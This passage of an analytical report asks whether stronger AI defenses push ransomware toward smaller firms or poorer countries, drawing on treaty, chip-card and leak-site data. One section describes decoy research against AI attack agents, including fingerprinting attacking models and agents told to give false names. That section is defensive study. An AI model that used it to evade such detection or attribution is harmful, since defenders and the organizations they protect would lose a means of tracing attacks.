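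Attackers can be slowed down just by believing a network contains decoys. In an earlier trial, researchers told a team of three testers that a network contained decoys when it had none. The testers spent a lot of time looking for them, confidently labeled real machines as fake and never realized there were no decoys. But testers in these experiments had little time and faced no consequences, which probably made them less careful than criminals would be.

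Few organizations make use of this effect. ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics*, a report on British trials with 121 organizations, found that only 10% announce that they use decoys. An announcement by one company might send attackers to another, as Ford's advertising did. A national program that announced its existence but kept its decoys' locations secret would be closer to American Lojack. The NCSC has planned decoys on a national scale, including at least 5,000 on the British internet and two million pieces of bait such as fake credentials, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*. The agency also warns that badly configured decoys can give attackers a way in.

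Decoys also work on AI attackers. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research in which AI agents kept acting on traps they said they had recognized. It proposes sending every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy of the application, where the attacker can keep working without doing harm. Wasting an AI agent's time costs the attacker little money, but this approach could also show defenders how the attack works.

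Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, measured what decoys add to ordinary repairs. A small AI model attacked a simulated service that leaked an access key. With the leak open, it stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. It failed in all 20 after Ghifiardi closed the leak, and in all 20 when a fake key replaced the real one. The decoy therefore stopped no more thefts than the repair did, but in 19 of the 20 decoy sessions it let the system identify and block the attacker. Placement mattered, since another small model ignored decoys beside a real leak. In a separate test, a legitimate AI agent picked up the fake key and lost its access.

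The block in Ghifiardi's experiment lasted 15 minutes, a small penalty for an attacker who can come back from another address. Defenders need to know who is attacking to impose a penalty closer to jail. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require an AI agent to name its model or write a short text before it gets fake passwords. They correctly identified the attacking model, out of 15, about 90% of the time. In a separate test, they correctly identified the agent program running the model, out of four, 92% of the time. When they instructed agents to give false names, the agents' wording still provided useful clues.

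These methods identify the attacker's software, not the person using it. They could still help if the attacker rents the model from a company that keeps customer records and can close the account. They would help much less against attackers who use open models or illegally resold access, both of which the NCSC saw in fall 2026.

Fake logins could cost criminals money even if no one is arrested. An affiliate who pays a broker $3,000 for access to a decoy loses that money, and the broker may lose a customer. Brokers who handle stolen logins in bulk would be in much the same position as the chop shops. If 3% of the logins on the market were fake, a broker who sold 50 a year and couldn't spot the fakes would have a 78% chance of selling at least one each year.

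## Whether attacks move to other countries

When Ford put Lojack into some of its Mexican models, some of the thefts moved to states outside the program. Online attackers can cross borders much more easily than car thieves, so a larger share of their attacks might move. The best direct evidence comes from an international treaty that took effect in different countries at different times.

### The Convention on Cybercrime

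The Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001, requires its members to outlaw common computer crimes and help each other investigate them. Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation*, studied the treaty's effect on denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or server with so much traffic that it stops working. Their data cover 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. By the end of that period, 23 of the countries were enforcing the treaty.

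The attackers in these data forged random return addresses. The victims' computers sent replies to those addresses, so researchers could detect the attacks by monitoring unused internet addresses. Hui and colleagues counted the attacked computers in each country relative to the number it had online, and compared this rate before and after enforcement began. They adjusted for daily worldwide changes and for each country's own trend, cybercrime laws and economic conditions such as unemployment.

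Enforcing the treaty reduced attacks by at least 11.8% on average. The reduction was as large as 68.7% in countries that enforced the treaty in full, according to a summary by HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Hui worked. Twelve of the 23 countries had opted out of some provisions, such as the requirement to preserve computer data for foreign investigators, and attacks on those countries did not fall. Hui and colleagues concluded that attackers worry about police in different countries working together.

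The estimated effect grew the longer a country had enforced the treaty:

| Year of enforcement | Change in victims compared with no enforcement |
|---|---|
| First | −19% |
| Second | −24% |
| Third | −38% |
| Fourth | −67% |

Only countries that joined early had reached a fourth year, so the fourth-year figure may partly reflect how those countries differ from the rest. Displacement could also inflate all four figures, as it would have inflated Lojack's benefit in a simple comparison of Mexican states. Hui and colleagues estimated a 16% reduction when they included only the 23 countries that enforced the treaty at some point.

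The study found signs of displacement. In one version of its model, a country that did not enforce the treaty had about 2% more victims for every ten-percentage-point rise in the share of its network connections that led to enforcing countries. If half of such a country's connections led to neighbors that all started enforcing, its victims would increase by about 12%, roughly as much as the average reduction in enforcing countries. The study did not estimate what share of the prevented attacks moved. That share also depends on how many victims each group of countries had to begin with, so the similar percentages do not show that all the prevented attacks moved.

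An earlier paper by two of the same researchers, *Cyber Attacks* (Wang and Kim, 2009), found that after a country signed the treaty, its share of the attacks launched from 62 countries fell by about 16 to 25%. It also cites a 2008 study by Ivan Png and colleagues, which found that American law enforcement substantially increased attacks from other countries. But these data show only the location of the attacking computer, which someone elsewhere may control. Criminals who worried about American police could have attacked the same victims through computers in another country.

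In posts that Hui and colleagues collected from a hacker forum, users showed the same concern with location. Some advised others to route attacks through countries that do not cooperate with foreign police. One user living in Eastern Europe described the laws there as lax and asked whether anyone had made money by threatening businesses with denial-of-service attacks. Most of the posts are about the risk of arrest where the attacker lives or where the equipment is, so they are weaker evidence about how attackers choose victims.

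The treaty is an imperfect parallel to AI hardening, because it made attackers more likely to be caught without making their targets harder to attack. Denial-of-service attackers can also switch targets by changing an address, while ransomware affiliates need a way into another network. That could make displacement smaller for ransomware, but ransomware criminals may be more determined because more money is at stake. The treaty also can't do much about attackers in countries that haven't joined. It had 81 members by October 2025, according to FDD (2025), an American research institute, but Russia and China had refused to sign.

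### Payment cards with chips

Chip cards are a closer parallel to hardening, because they make fraud harder whether or not anyone is arrested. Older cards store their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy onto a blank card. A chip is much harder to copy, and a PIN stops a thief from using a stolen card in a shop. Britain began introducing chip and PIN cards in about 2004 and made the PIN compulsory for most shop purchases in February 2006.

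The British card industry's trade body published the losses on British cards each year, in millions of pounds:

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | 187 | 64 | 61 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Stolen details used online, by phone or by mail | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud, including other types | 505 | 610 | 341 |
| Part of the total committed abroad | 93 | 230 | 80 |

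The PIN worked well against the thefts it was meant to stop, and losses from lost, stolen and intercepted cards fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008. Over the same period, losses from stolen card details rose by £178 million and losses from counterfeit cards by £40 million. British cards still had a magnetic stripe so that they would work abroad. Criminals copied the stripe and used the counterfeits in countries without chip cards. Fraud abroad more than doubled, while fraud within Britain fell from £412 million to £380 million.

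Total losses were therefore higher in 2008 than before chip and PIN, but that doesn't show how much fraud moved, because online shopping was growing fast and some of the extra online fraud would have happened anyway. Criminals found substitutes for a few years, but many of these became harder to use as more countries adopted chips and banks improved their fraud detection. By 2011 total losses were about a third lower than in 2004.

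The United States moved to chips later. In October 2015 the card networks began holding shops that could not read chip cards responsible for certain counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve found that fraud on in-person card payments fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote payments rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The increase was larger than the decrease, so all the prevented fraud could have moved online, but growth in online shopping could also explain much of the increase.

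Card fraud probably moves between countries more easily than ransomware does. Criminals who had copied the magnetic stripe on a British card could use the data in an American shop, but a stolen login to a British company is useless against a Brazilian one. Attacks on a multinational with a poorly protected foreign office are more like card fraud. If the office connects to the main network, hardening headquarters may lead attackers to come in through the office instead.

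### The rise in Asia

S-RM, a company that helps organizations respond to cyberattacks, argues that ransomware is already moving into Asia. Its report *All eyes to the East* (2026) says attackers are "expanding their hunting grounds" as defenses and recovery improve in developed markets. The report counts about 660 Asian organizations on leak sites in 2025, more than double the number in 2024. S-RM's *2026 Cyber Incident Insights Report* (2026), based on more than 800 incidents the company handled, also describes groups moving into Asia at an unprecedented pace.

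The later report gives a smaller increase. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, leak sites named over 760 organizations in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025, up 59%, with a 71% increase in East and Southeast Asia. These figures are hard to reconcile with a doubling to 660 victims in Asia. A 59% rise to 760 implies about 478 victims across the region in 2024, while the doubling implies at most 330 in Asia. Victims in the rest of the region would then have fallen from at least 148 to about 100, although S-RM also reports that ransomware cases in Australia rose by 27%. The two counts may use different definitions or sources.

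Even a 59% rise is weak evidence of displacement without a comparison to the rest of the world. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, reports that leak-site victims rose roughly 50% worldwide in 2025. If the counts are comparable, the region's share of victims grew by only about 6% (1.59 ÷ 1.50 = 1.06), for example from 10% of the world total to 10.6%. SecurityBrief Asia's *AI-driven ransomware attacks surge, most go unreported* (2026) cites a lower worldwide figure from the security company BlackFog, a 37% rise in attacks that appeared on leak sites but that victims had not disclosed. With that baseline, the region's share would have grown by about 16%.

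The region had about 282 more victims in 2025 than in 2024. Growth at the worldwide rate would have added 239 by Chainalysis's figure or 177 by BlackFog's, which leaves between 43 and 105 victims that worldwide growth does not explain. Displacement could account for some of them, but so could the other causes S-RM gives, such as rapid digitization and stricter privacy laws that make a threat to publish data more frightening.

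S-RM's best evidence that attackers are targeting Asia comes from seven ransomware groups that appeared in 2025. Between 31% and 50% of each group's victims were in Asia, compared with 9% for Qilin, the most active group worldwide. Together, the seven groups named 121 Asian victims, about 18% of the Asian total. But Qilin alone had about 104 victims there, because it had 1,153 worldwide. S-RM also chose these seven groups because they focused on Asia, so they do not show how new groups generally behave.

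It is also unclear whether any attackers moved, because some of these groups may be newcomers that never attacked companies elsewhere. Investigators could find out by tracing the groups' members, code or cryptocurrency payments back to earlier attacks, but S-RM does not report doing so.

The rise also came before any company had access to Mythos, so the strongest AI defenses cannot have caused it. Earlier AI tools and better backups might have contributed. If they drove attackers out of rich countries, the number of victims there should have fallen, or at least grown more slowly than elsewhere. More than 60% of the incidents S-RM handled in 2025 involved American companies, but that partly reflects where S-RM has clients, and it cannot show a trend without a comparable figure for earlier years.

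Attacks seem to have continued spreading within Asia in early 2026. *Ransomware Power Shifts to Fewer, Bigger Groups in 2026* (Val, 2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, Thailand entered the security company Check Point's list of the ten most-targeted countries for the first time. But one busy group can be enough to put a country on such a list for a single quarter.

### Africa and Latin America

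Figures for poorer regions mostly come from security software that detects ransomware on customers' computers. Unlike leak-site counts, these figures include attacks that the software stopped, and they can count one attack many times. INTERPOL's *Asia and South Pacific Cyber Threat Assessment Report 2025/2026* reports more than 135,000 ransomware attacks in the region in 2024, about 280 times the number of leak-site victims implied by S-RM's figures. The news story INTERPOL cites for this number covers only Southeast Asia.

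African figures have similar problems. INTERPOL's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) uses data from TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro. South Africa had 92% of the continent's ransomware detections in 2025. Cabo Verde, an island country with about half a million people, came second with 16,997, or 4%. These figures imply roughly 390,000 in South Africa. The year before, INTERPOL had reported 17,849 there, also from Trend Micro data. A more than twentyfold rise in one year probably means the company changed what it counted or how.

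South Africa's large share of TrendAI's ransomware detections suggests that attackers are not simply looking for the weakest country. INTERPOL describes southern Africa as the continent's most digitally advanced region and also its most heavily targeted. South Africa has some of the continent's most developed cybercrime laws, but it also has large companies and many connected systems. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, found 44% of Africa's exploitable flaws there in 2025, much less than the country's share of ransomware detections. Part of this difference may be because TrendAI has more customers there.

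Many cyberattacks in Africa are never counted. INTERPOL surveyed 36 African countries, and 89% of them called underreporting a persistent problem. Some countries have no formal way to report an attack, and some organizations don't report attacks because they fear for their reputation. A few countries, including Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana, require organizations to report breaches within one to three days. If attacks moved from a country with such a rule to one without, the official figures would show a decrease even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

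Security MEA's *Kaspersky Outlines Ransomware Trends for Anti‑Ransomware Day 2026* (2026) gives the share of organizations where the security company Kaspersky detected ransomware, rather than the number of detections, so regions can be roughly compared. In 2025 the share was 8.13% in Latin America, 7.89% in the Asia-Pacific region, 7.62% in Africa and 3.82% in Europe. An organization in Latin America was therefore about twice as likely as one in Europe to have ransomware reach a computer protected by Kaspersky.

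These figures cover a single year, so they cannot show whether attacks moved from Europe to Latin America. European organizations may also stop more attacks before ransomware reaches a computer, for example when a phishing email arrives. But the figures make it unlikely that poorer regions were safe before large companies adopted the latest AI defenses. Attackers were already reaching many organizations there, which fits the expansion view at least as well as the displacement view.

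### What keeps attackers in rich countries

DLA Piper notes that American companies are attractive victims because many are large and cannot tolerate long interruptions. An attacker may earn less from a company in a poor country, even one with weak security, because the company can't pay as much. The same was true of the small firms in the earlier worked example.

Language differences also make it harder to attack organizations in other countries. An affiliate has to find out which files are valuable, write a convincing threat and negotiate with managers who may not speak English or Russian. AI can now do much of this. S-RM noticed in 2025 that messages from established groups had become more polished and psychologically effective, apparently because the groups used language models. Affiliates outside Russia and its neighbors also became better at imitating local people to trick staff.

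Cheaper translation could change what hardening does. With invented figures, suppose an attempt on a large foreign firm succeeds 15% of the time and yields $200,000. It costs the usual $10,000, plus $15,000 for translation and local research, so it earns

**0.15 × $200,000 − $25,000 = $5,000**

If AI does the translation and research for almost nothing, the attempt earns $20,000. In a rich country, as in the earlier example, an attempt on a large firm earns $30,000, or $10,000 if hardening cuts the success rate from 10% to 5%. With 100 attempts a month, the results are:

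| | Without AI translation | With AI translation |
|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 10 victims in the rich country | 10 victims in the rich country |
| Hardening | 5 victims in the rich country | 15 victims abroad |

In this example, when firms in the rich country harden their defenses, attackers without AI translation stay there and the number of victims halves, while attackers with AI translation move all their attempts abroad. In the second case, total ransom payments still fall from $4.0 million to $3.0 million a month, but foreign firms pay the full amount. AI translation alone doesn't move any attacks, because attackers earn more in the rich country until its firms harden their defenses.

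AI also makes it easier to find weak targets in any country. INTERPOL describes automated tools in Africa that can check tens of thousands of systems per second for outdated software and badly configured cloud services. The flaws they find there are mostly old and well known. Stolen passwords are also easy to get. During one operation, INTERPOL found that RedLine, a program that steals logins, was the most popular of its kind in Asia and the South Pacific, with victims in countries as small as Kiribati and Timor-Leste. Brokers may therefore already have access to organizations in places that ransomware groups used to ignore.

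Some of the other conditions that make rich countries attractive to attackers are also spreading. S-RM expects wider insurance coverage to make Asian companies more attractive targets, and new privacy laws there let criminals make a threat they already use in Europe and North America. These changes could draw attacks to Asia even if American companies did not improve their defenses.

The surge in Japan in fall 2026 may be an early sign that language protects companies less than it used to. It suggests that attacks displaced abroad could first hit large companies in wealthy countries that attackers once found inconvenient, then places with less money to take. Japan is a rich country, so the surge doesn't show attackers moving to poorer ones.

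## What ransomware data show about the size of victims

If stronger defenses at large organizations push attackers to small ones, ransomware victims should be getting smaller on average. Some security companies believe they are. The evidence comes from leak sites, companies that help victims respond, surveys and official reports. Each source misses different victims, so an apparent change in targets may only reflect a change in which victims get counted.

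### What each source leaves out

The largest counts of ransomware victims come from leak sites. The third quarter of 2026 set a record by every count: GuidePoint found 2,760 victims, Check Point found 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*), and the research firm Comparitech found 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

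Of the 2,627 victims Comparitech counted, only 247, about 9%, had confirmed an attack. Many of the others may have kept quiet, but ransomware groups also lie about their victims. In 2025, Arete, a company that responds to attacks, saw several groups repost old victims or copy names from other groups' sites, according to Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026). In July 2026, a group called DeadLock listed a batch of victims apparently from older attacks.

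A single campaign can also reverse the apparent trend in victim counts. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports 7.1% fewer listed victims than a year earlier. But the ransomware group Cl0p had posted about 390 victims of one campaign in early 2025, and excluding Cl0p, the total rose by 5.3%.

Leak sites mostly list victims who have not paid, so a rise in listings might just mean that more victims are refusing to pay, as speakers suggested on a live stream summarized in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?*.

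That effect could be large. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid in 2025, down from 63.8% in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. If groups listed every victim who refused to pay and nobody else, listings would have risen from about 36 to 72 per 100 attacks, so total listings would have doubled even with the same number of attacks. Listings actually rose by about 50% in 2025, which on that assumption would mean attacks fell by about a quarter.

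The share of victims who paid fell much less among clients of Coveware, a company that helps victims respond and negotiate. It went from about 30% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, going by the quarterly rates in Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026). By the same reasoning, that drop would have raised listings by only 9%, and most of the increase in attacks would be real. The insurer Cowbell also saw 45% more ransomware attacks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026), though it may have gained customers.

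Incident response companies like Coveware know how many people each victim employs and whether it paid the ransom. But they see only the victims who hire them, so a dental practice that can't afford their help is unlikely to appear in their data. Veeam, which owns Coveware, cautions that the data are "not a representative market sample." The samples also seem small, because the percentages Coveware published for the second quarter of 2026 all match whole numbers of cases out of 99, such as 19.2% (19 cases) and 35.4% (35 cases).

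Surveys can reach victims who paid quietly and never appeared on a leak site. For Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a research firm interviewed IT and security managers at 2,158 organizations hit by ransomware in the previous year. All had between 100 and 5,000 employees, so the survey leaves out the smallest firms. It also can't show whether the typical victim is smaller than in past years, because Sophos has kept the mix of sizes much the same for seven years.

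Only a fraction of attacks are reported to the FBI, according to a statement at an April 2026 hearing of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions from banks, counted 4,194 ransomware incidents from 2022 to 2024, with more than $2.1 billion in payments. Banks detect a ransom when a victim pays it, so these records overrepresent victims who paid, unlike leak sites, which overrepresent those who refused.

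The median ransom payment was $59,556 in Chainalysis's records for 2025, $325,000 among Coveware's clients in the last quarter of that year, and $769,000 in Sophos's survey in early 2026. Coveware and Sophos probably see larger victims than Chainalysis does.

### The claim of a "structural shift"

In the Chainalysis report, Corsin Camichel, founder of the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, describes "a structural shift in targeting," with fewer large intrusions and more attacks on small and medium firms. Camichel says attackers are making this shift because they assume smaller victims pay faster, and does not mention better security at large firms.

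Camichel gave no numbers for victim size. The figures Chainalysis published with the remark cover claimed victims, which rose 50% in 2025, and total payments, which fell 8% to $820 million. Invezz's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026) nevertheless presented the shift as a Chainalysis finding and attributed it to tougher police action and large firms' refusal to pay.

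The fall in payments may not be real either. Chainalysis first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it identified more payments. It expects similar revisions to bring the 2025 total, first estimated at $820 million, close to or above $900 million. The first estimate for 2025 is about 1% higher than the first estimate for 2024.

The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* drew the opposite conclusion from the same report. It linked a rise in the median payment, from $12,738 to about $59,600, to gangs concentrating on larger victims.

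The median ransom payment can rise even if attackers don't change their targets, because fewer small victims may pay. Suppose 40 small firms pay $10,000 each and 20 large firms pay $100,000 each, so the median payment is $10,000. The next year, attackers hit the same mix of firms, and 20 large firms pay the same amount again, but only 10 small ones do. The median rises to $100,000.

Coveware's cases confirm that payments are a poor guide to the size of victims. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) gives a median victim of 362 employees for the third quarter of 2025. The median fell to 200 in the next quarter, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), and then rose to 500 and 750. In each of the four quarters, the median payment moved in the opposite direction:

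| Quarter | Median victim (employees) | Median payment | Cases involving Akira or Qilin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 362 (+27%) | $140,000 (−65%) | 44% |
| Q4 2025 | 200 (−45%) | $325,000 (+132%) | 27% |
| Q1 2026 | 500 (+150%) | $300,750 (−7%) | 20% |
| Q2 2026 | 750 (+50%) | $150,000 (−50%) | 8–12% |

The median victim roughly doubled in size over these nine months, the opposite of what the displacement view predicts. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) attributes the growth to a surge in targeted attacks on big companies, mainly by groups that steal data without encrypting it. It adds that the median falls when a larger share of attacks comes from ransomware services that take whatever victims they can get.

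That explanation only partly fits the table. The share of cases from Akira and Qilin, two such services, dropped between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, yet the median victim became smaller.

Chance may explain some of these swings. Firms with more than 10,000 employees made up 13% of cases in the first quarter of 2026 and 19.2% in the second, according to Veeam and to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised*. If the samples were about 85 and 99 cases, as the published percentages suggest, the number of these firms rose from 11 to 19. A difference that small could easily arise without any change in attackers' behavior.

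### Victims by revenue

Larger samples come from Black Kite, a company that rates organizations' exposure to cyberattacks. Its *Who Gets Hit* covers 13,336 ransomware incidents in North America and Europe from January 2023 to June 2026 in which the victim's revenue was known. Black Kite calls a firm mid-market if its annual revenue is between $10 million and $1 billion.

| Victim's yearly revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
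|---|---|---|---|
| $10–50 million | 1,171 | 1,391 | 1,821 |
| $50–500 million | 1,023 | 970 | 1,474 |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 126 | 70 | 45 |
| Mid-market share of all victims | 74.6% | 72.1% | 74.0% |

The mid-market share was 72.3% in the first half of 2026, so it had barely changed in three and a half years. Help Net Security's *Ransomware attackers are zeroing in on mid-market companies* reports the same share, although its headline suggests a change.

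Attacks could have shifted toward smaller firms even though the mid-market share held steady, because the largest mid-market company earns a hundred times as much as the smallest. The table shows some sign of this. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of victims fell by 64% in the top band and rose by 56% in the bottom band. But the top band had only 81 fewer victims, so even if all those attacks had moved to the bottom band, they would account for only an eighth of its increase of 650.

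The best evidence for a shift is in Black Kite's *Ransomware Victim Analysis*, which covers the whole world and compares the year to March 2026 with the year before. Victims on leak sites rose from 6,046 to 7,551. The shares below are for victims with known revenue:

| Victim's yearly revenue | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10 million | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| $10–50 million | 40.1% | 37.4% |
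| $50–100 million | 25.1% | 29.3% |
| Over $100 million | 13.9% | 9.5% |

Large firms' share of ransomware victims fell by about a third, but small firms did not account for all of the corresponding increase. The share rose most among firms earning between $50 million and $100 million, and it fell among firms in the band just below them. This resembles the behavior of Italian bank robbers, who moved to similar banks without guards.

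These figures allow a rough estimate of how much displacement there could have been. If the shares hold for all victims, the number of large victims fell from about 840 to 720, while the number of smaller ones rose by about 1,630. If the number of large victims had grown by 25%, as the total did, there would have been about 1,050, which is about 330 more than there were. If attackers replaced each of those 330 with one smaller victim, displacement would explain a fifth of the increase in smaller victims. If they replaced each with two, as in the earlier worked example, it would explain two-fifths, and most of the increase would still need another explanation.

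Even that estimate may be too high, because large firms can disappear from the lists even if no attacker switches to smaller targets. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts on large firms, of which 10 succeed, and 100 on small firms, of which 20 succeed. If better defenses cut the successes at large firms to 2, small firms' share of victims rises from 67% (20 of 30) to 91% (20 of 22), although the number of attacks on them has not changed.

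Other figures suggest no change. NordStellar's *Ransomware statistics*, from a security company that monitors leak sites, reports that companies with fewer than 200 employees and up to $25 million in revenue suffered the most attacks in 2025, as in 2024. In April to June 2026, the shares in Black Kite's data shifted modestly back toward firms earning over $50 million.

### Most victims are small, but most firms are smaller still

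Many reports that attackers prefer small firms are based on the number of victims rather than the risk to each firm. The statement at the House hearing cites private-sector data showing that ransomware gangs target small and medium businesses four times as often as large organizations, but there are far more small firms. Suppose a country has 99,000 small firms and 1,000 large ones, and criminals attack 400 small firms and 100 large ones. The small firms suffer four times as many attacks, but each has about a 0.4% risk of being attacked, compared with 10% for each large firm.

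Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found ransomware in 88% of breaches at small firms and 39% of those at large ones. These percentages describe the mix of breaches at each kind of firm, not how likely a firm is to suffer a breach. Writers often misread them. TorchSec's *Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's blog post, takes them to mean that attackers have lost interest in large firms.

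Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 small firms have 100 breaches, 88 of them with ransomware, and 1,000 large firms also have 100 breaches, 39 of them with ransomware. The risk of ransomware would then be 0.88% for a small firm and 3.9% for a large one. Ransomware makes up a smaller share of breaches at large firms because they also suffer many other kinds, such as spying. Small firms may also miss some of those other kinds, because ransomware attackers leave a note, while an intruder who only copies files may go unnoticed if nobody monitors the firm's systems.

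### How often attacks fail

Large organizations seem to stop more attacks. In the Sophos survey, 46% of victims with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped the attack before the criminals could encrypt data or demand money, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 250 employees. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, the advantage doesn't grow steadily with size. The rate was 43% for firms with 251 to 500 employees, 42% for those with 501 to 1,000 and 40% for those with 1,001 to 3,000. Attackers who succeeded at the largest firms were more likely to steal data as well as encrypt it. Many firms of all sizes blamed a shortage of security staff, including 43% of the smallest and 40% of the largest.

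Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a summary of the survey, concludes that small businesses bear "a disproportionate share of the damage." The gap in success rates alone doesn't establish this, because Sophos interviewed only victims, so it could not compare how likely firms of different sizes are to be attacked.

The gap in success rates is also small compared with the gap in ransom payments. An attack in the survey was about 1.2 times as likely to succeed at one of the smallest firms as at one of the largest. But the median ransom payment was $50,000 for organizations with under $50 million in revenue and $1.29 million, about 26 times as much, for those with $1.1 to $5 billion. The difference in success rates alone would not give attackers enough reason to prefer small firms. The survey probably understates that difference, though, because it leaves out attempts that were blocked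 too early to be counted as ransomware attacks.

### Other reasons the mix of victims might change

Police action can change the mix of victim sizes without any firm improving its security. In February 2024 police took down LockBit's systems. That year Black Kite counted fewer victims in the two larger mid-market bands, while the number of victims earning $10 to $50 million rose by 19%. Police may have caused this shift, which looks like displacement, by disrupting groups that attacked larger firms. The 2023 figures may also have been unusually high for large firms, because that year Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program. Coveware estimated that this affected between 2,000 and 3,000 organizations directly or indirectly.

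When police close a large group, its affiliates often join or start other groups. In PropertyCasualty360's *Travelers ransomware attacks hit near record high* (2026), the insurer Travelers argues that catching one group matters less when attacks are spread across many changing groups, and that more groups can carry out more attacks. LockBit never fully recovered. Pogorelec reports that it listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026, perhaps because its former affiliates had found other partners.

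New ransomware groups may prefer easier victims or lack the skill to attack difficult ones. Black Kite counted 61 new groups in the year to March 2026. Their median lifespan was 4.9 months, compared with 12.8 months for the previous year's new groups. Black Kite suspects that AI helped inexperienced criminals write ransomware that soon broke, but says it cannot prove this.

New groups can't fully explain the smaller share of large victims unless they also replaced older groups. If newcomers had accounted for all the growth in victims and never listed a firm earning over $100 million, the share of such firms would have fallen from 13.9% to 11.1%. It actually fell to 9.5%, so established groups must have listed fewer large firms, whether because they attacked fewer, failed more often or shut down.

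Victims' refusal to pay is another cause, and much of it has little to do with AI. Coveware estimates that about 25% of victims paid in Cl0p's first mass data theft in 2021 and about 2.5% in the MOVEit campaign. It recorded no payments in a 2024 campaign. Lawyers had learned that paying does not remove the duty to report a leak and that criminals often keep the files. A company that restores its systems from backups has hardened itself, because attacking it is less rewarding, but a company can also make attacks less rewarding without buying any protection if it stops believing criminals' promises.

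Refusals to pay could push attackers toward either smaller or larger companies. Camichel's comment implies that they turn to small firms for quick payments. Coveware expects them to spend more on each attack and look for companies that can pay a very large ransom, because when fewer victims pay, each payment has to cover the cost of more failed attacks. Coveware's figures support both ideas. Akira, which attacks firms of any size in bulk, gets paid more often than average, while groups that pursue only big companies demand more money but get paid less often.

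Attackers may also change their method instead of their target. Coveware observes that large companies escaped many earlier attacks because they had fixed known flaws and followed other basic precautions. Criminals now try to get past those defenses by deceiving or bribing employees. A member of the Medusa group offered a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access through a work computer. Members of the Silent Ransom group phone law firms posing as IT support, and some have walked into offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer. AI systems that repair software can't stop an employee from letting an intruder use a computer, although monitoring might detect files being copied out of the network.

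Cheaper access could increase attacks on small firms even if large firms had not improved their defenses. The average price of access to a victim's network fell 69%, from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security company Darkweb IQ cited by Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ attributes the drop to AI tools and an oversupply of stolen logins. Access with full control of a big company's network still sells at a premium, so the savings are probably greatest for attacks on smaller firms. Cheaper access would remove a substantial part of the $4,000 cost of an attempt on a small firm in the worked example.

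### Which view the figures fit

Overall, the figures fit the expansion view better than the other two. Attackers' income was roughly level in 2025, whereas the displacement view predicts that it would fall as they settled for smaller victims. The number of listed victims rose in almost every revenue band, as expected if attacks had become cheaper, and large numbers of victims refusing to pay would explain why income did not rise too.

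As in Asia, the rise began before any company had access to Mythos. Black Kite counted an average of 484 victims a month from April to September 2025 and 775 a month from October to March 2026. The victims listed from April to June 2026 were slightly larger than before. This is a weak test of the newest defenses, because groups may take months to attack a company and publish its name, as Black Basta did.

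The record third quarter of 2026 also looks more like expansion. Check Point counted 117 active groups, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never listed a victim before. The ten busiest groups accounted for 49% of victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. This is a reason to be cautious about any change in victim size in late 2026, because the mix of victims now depends on many small groups that may last only months.

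Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (October 2026) describes the same breakup. No group accounted for more than 6% of its cases in the third quarter. The median payment rose to $400,000 and the average fell to about $1.03 million. Coveware thinks criminals were demanding more from medium-sized firms while large firms refused to pay millions just to keep stolen files private. Nearly 80% of victims did not pay.

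The diffusion view fits these counts least well, since it predicts that attacks on small firms stay level or fall. It could still be partly right if refusals to pay inflated the leak-site counts, or if attacks would have risen faster without the hardening. The counts don't rule out displacement either, since Black Kite's data are consistent with some displacement and none of these sources covers the smallest firms well.

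### What a proper test would need

To measure displacement, researchers would need to know when each large organization adopted AI defenses. If hospital groups installed them in January and retail chains in July, researchers could compare attacks on small clinics and small shops between those months. A larger rise in attacks on the clinics would point to displacement. But some attackers who gave up on hospital groups might go after shops instead, which would hide part of the effect. Identifying whom the clinics' attackers had targeted earlier would give more direct evidence.

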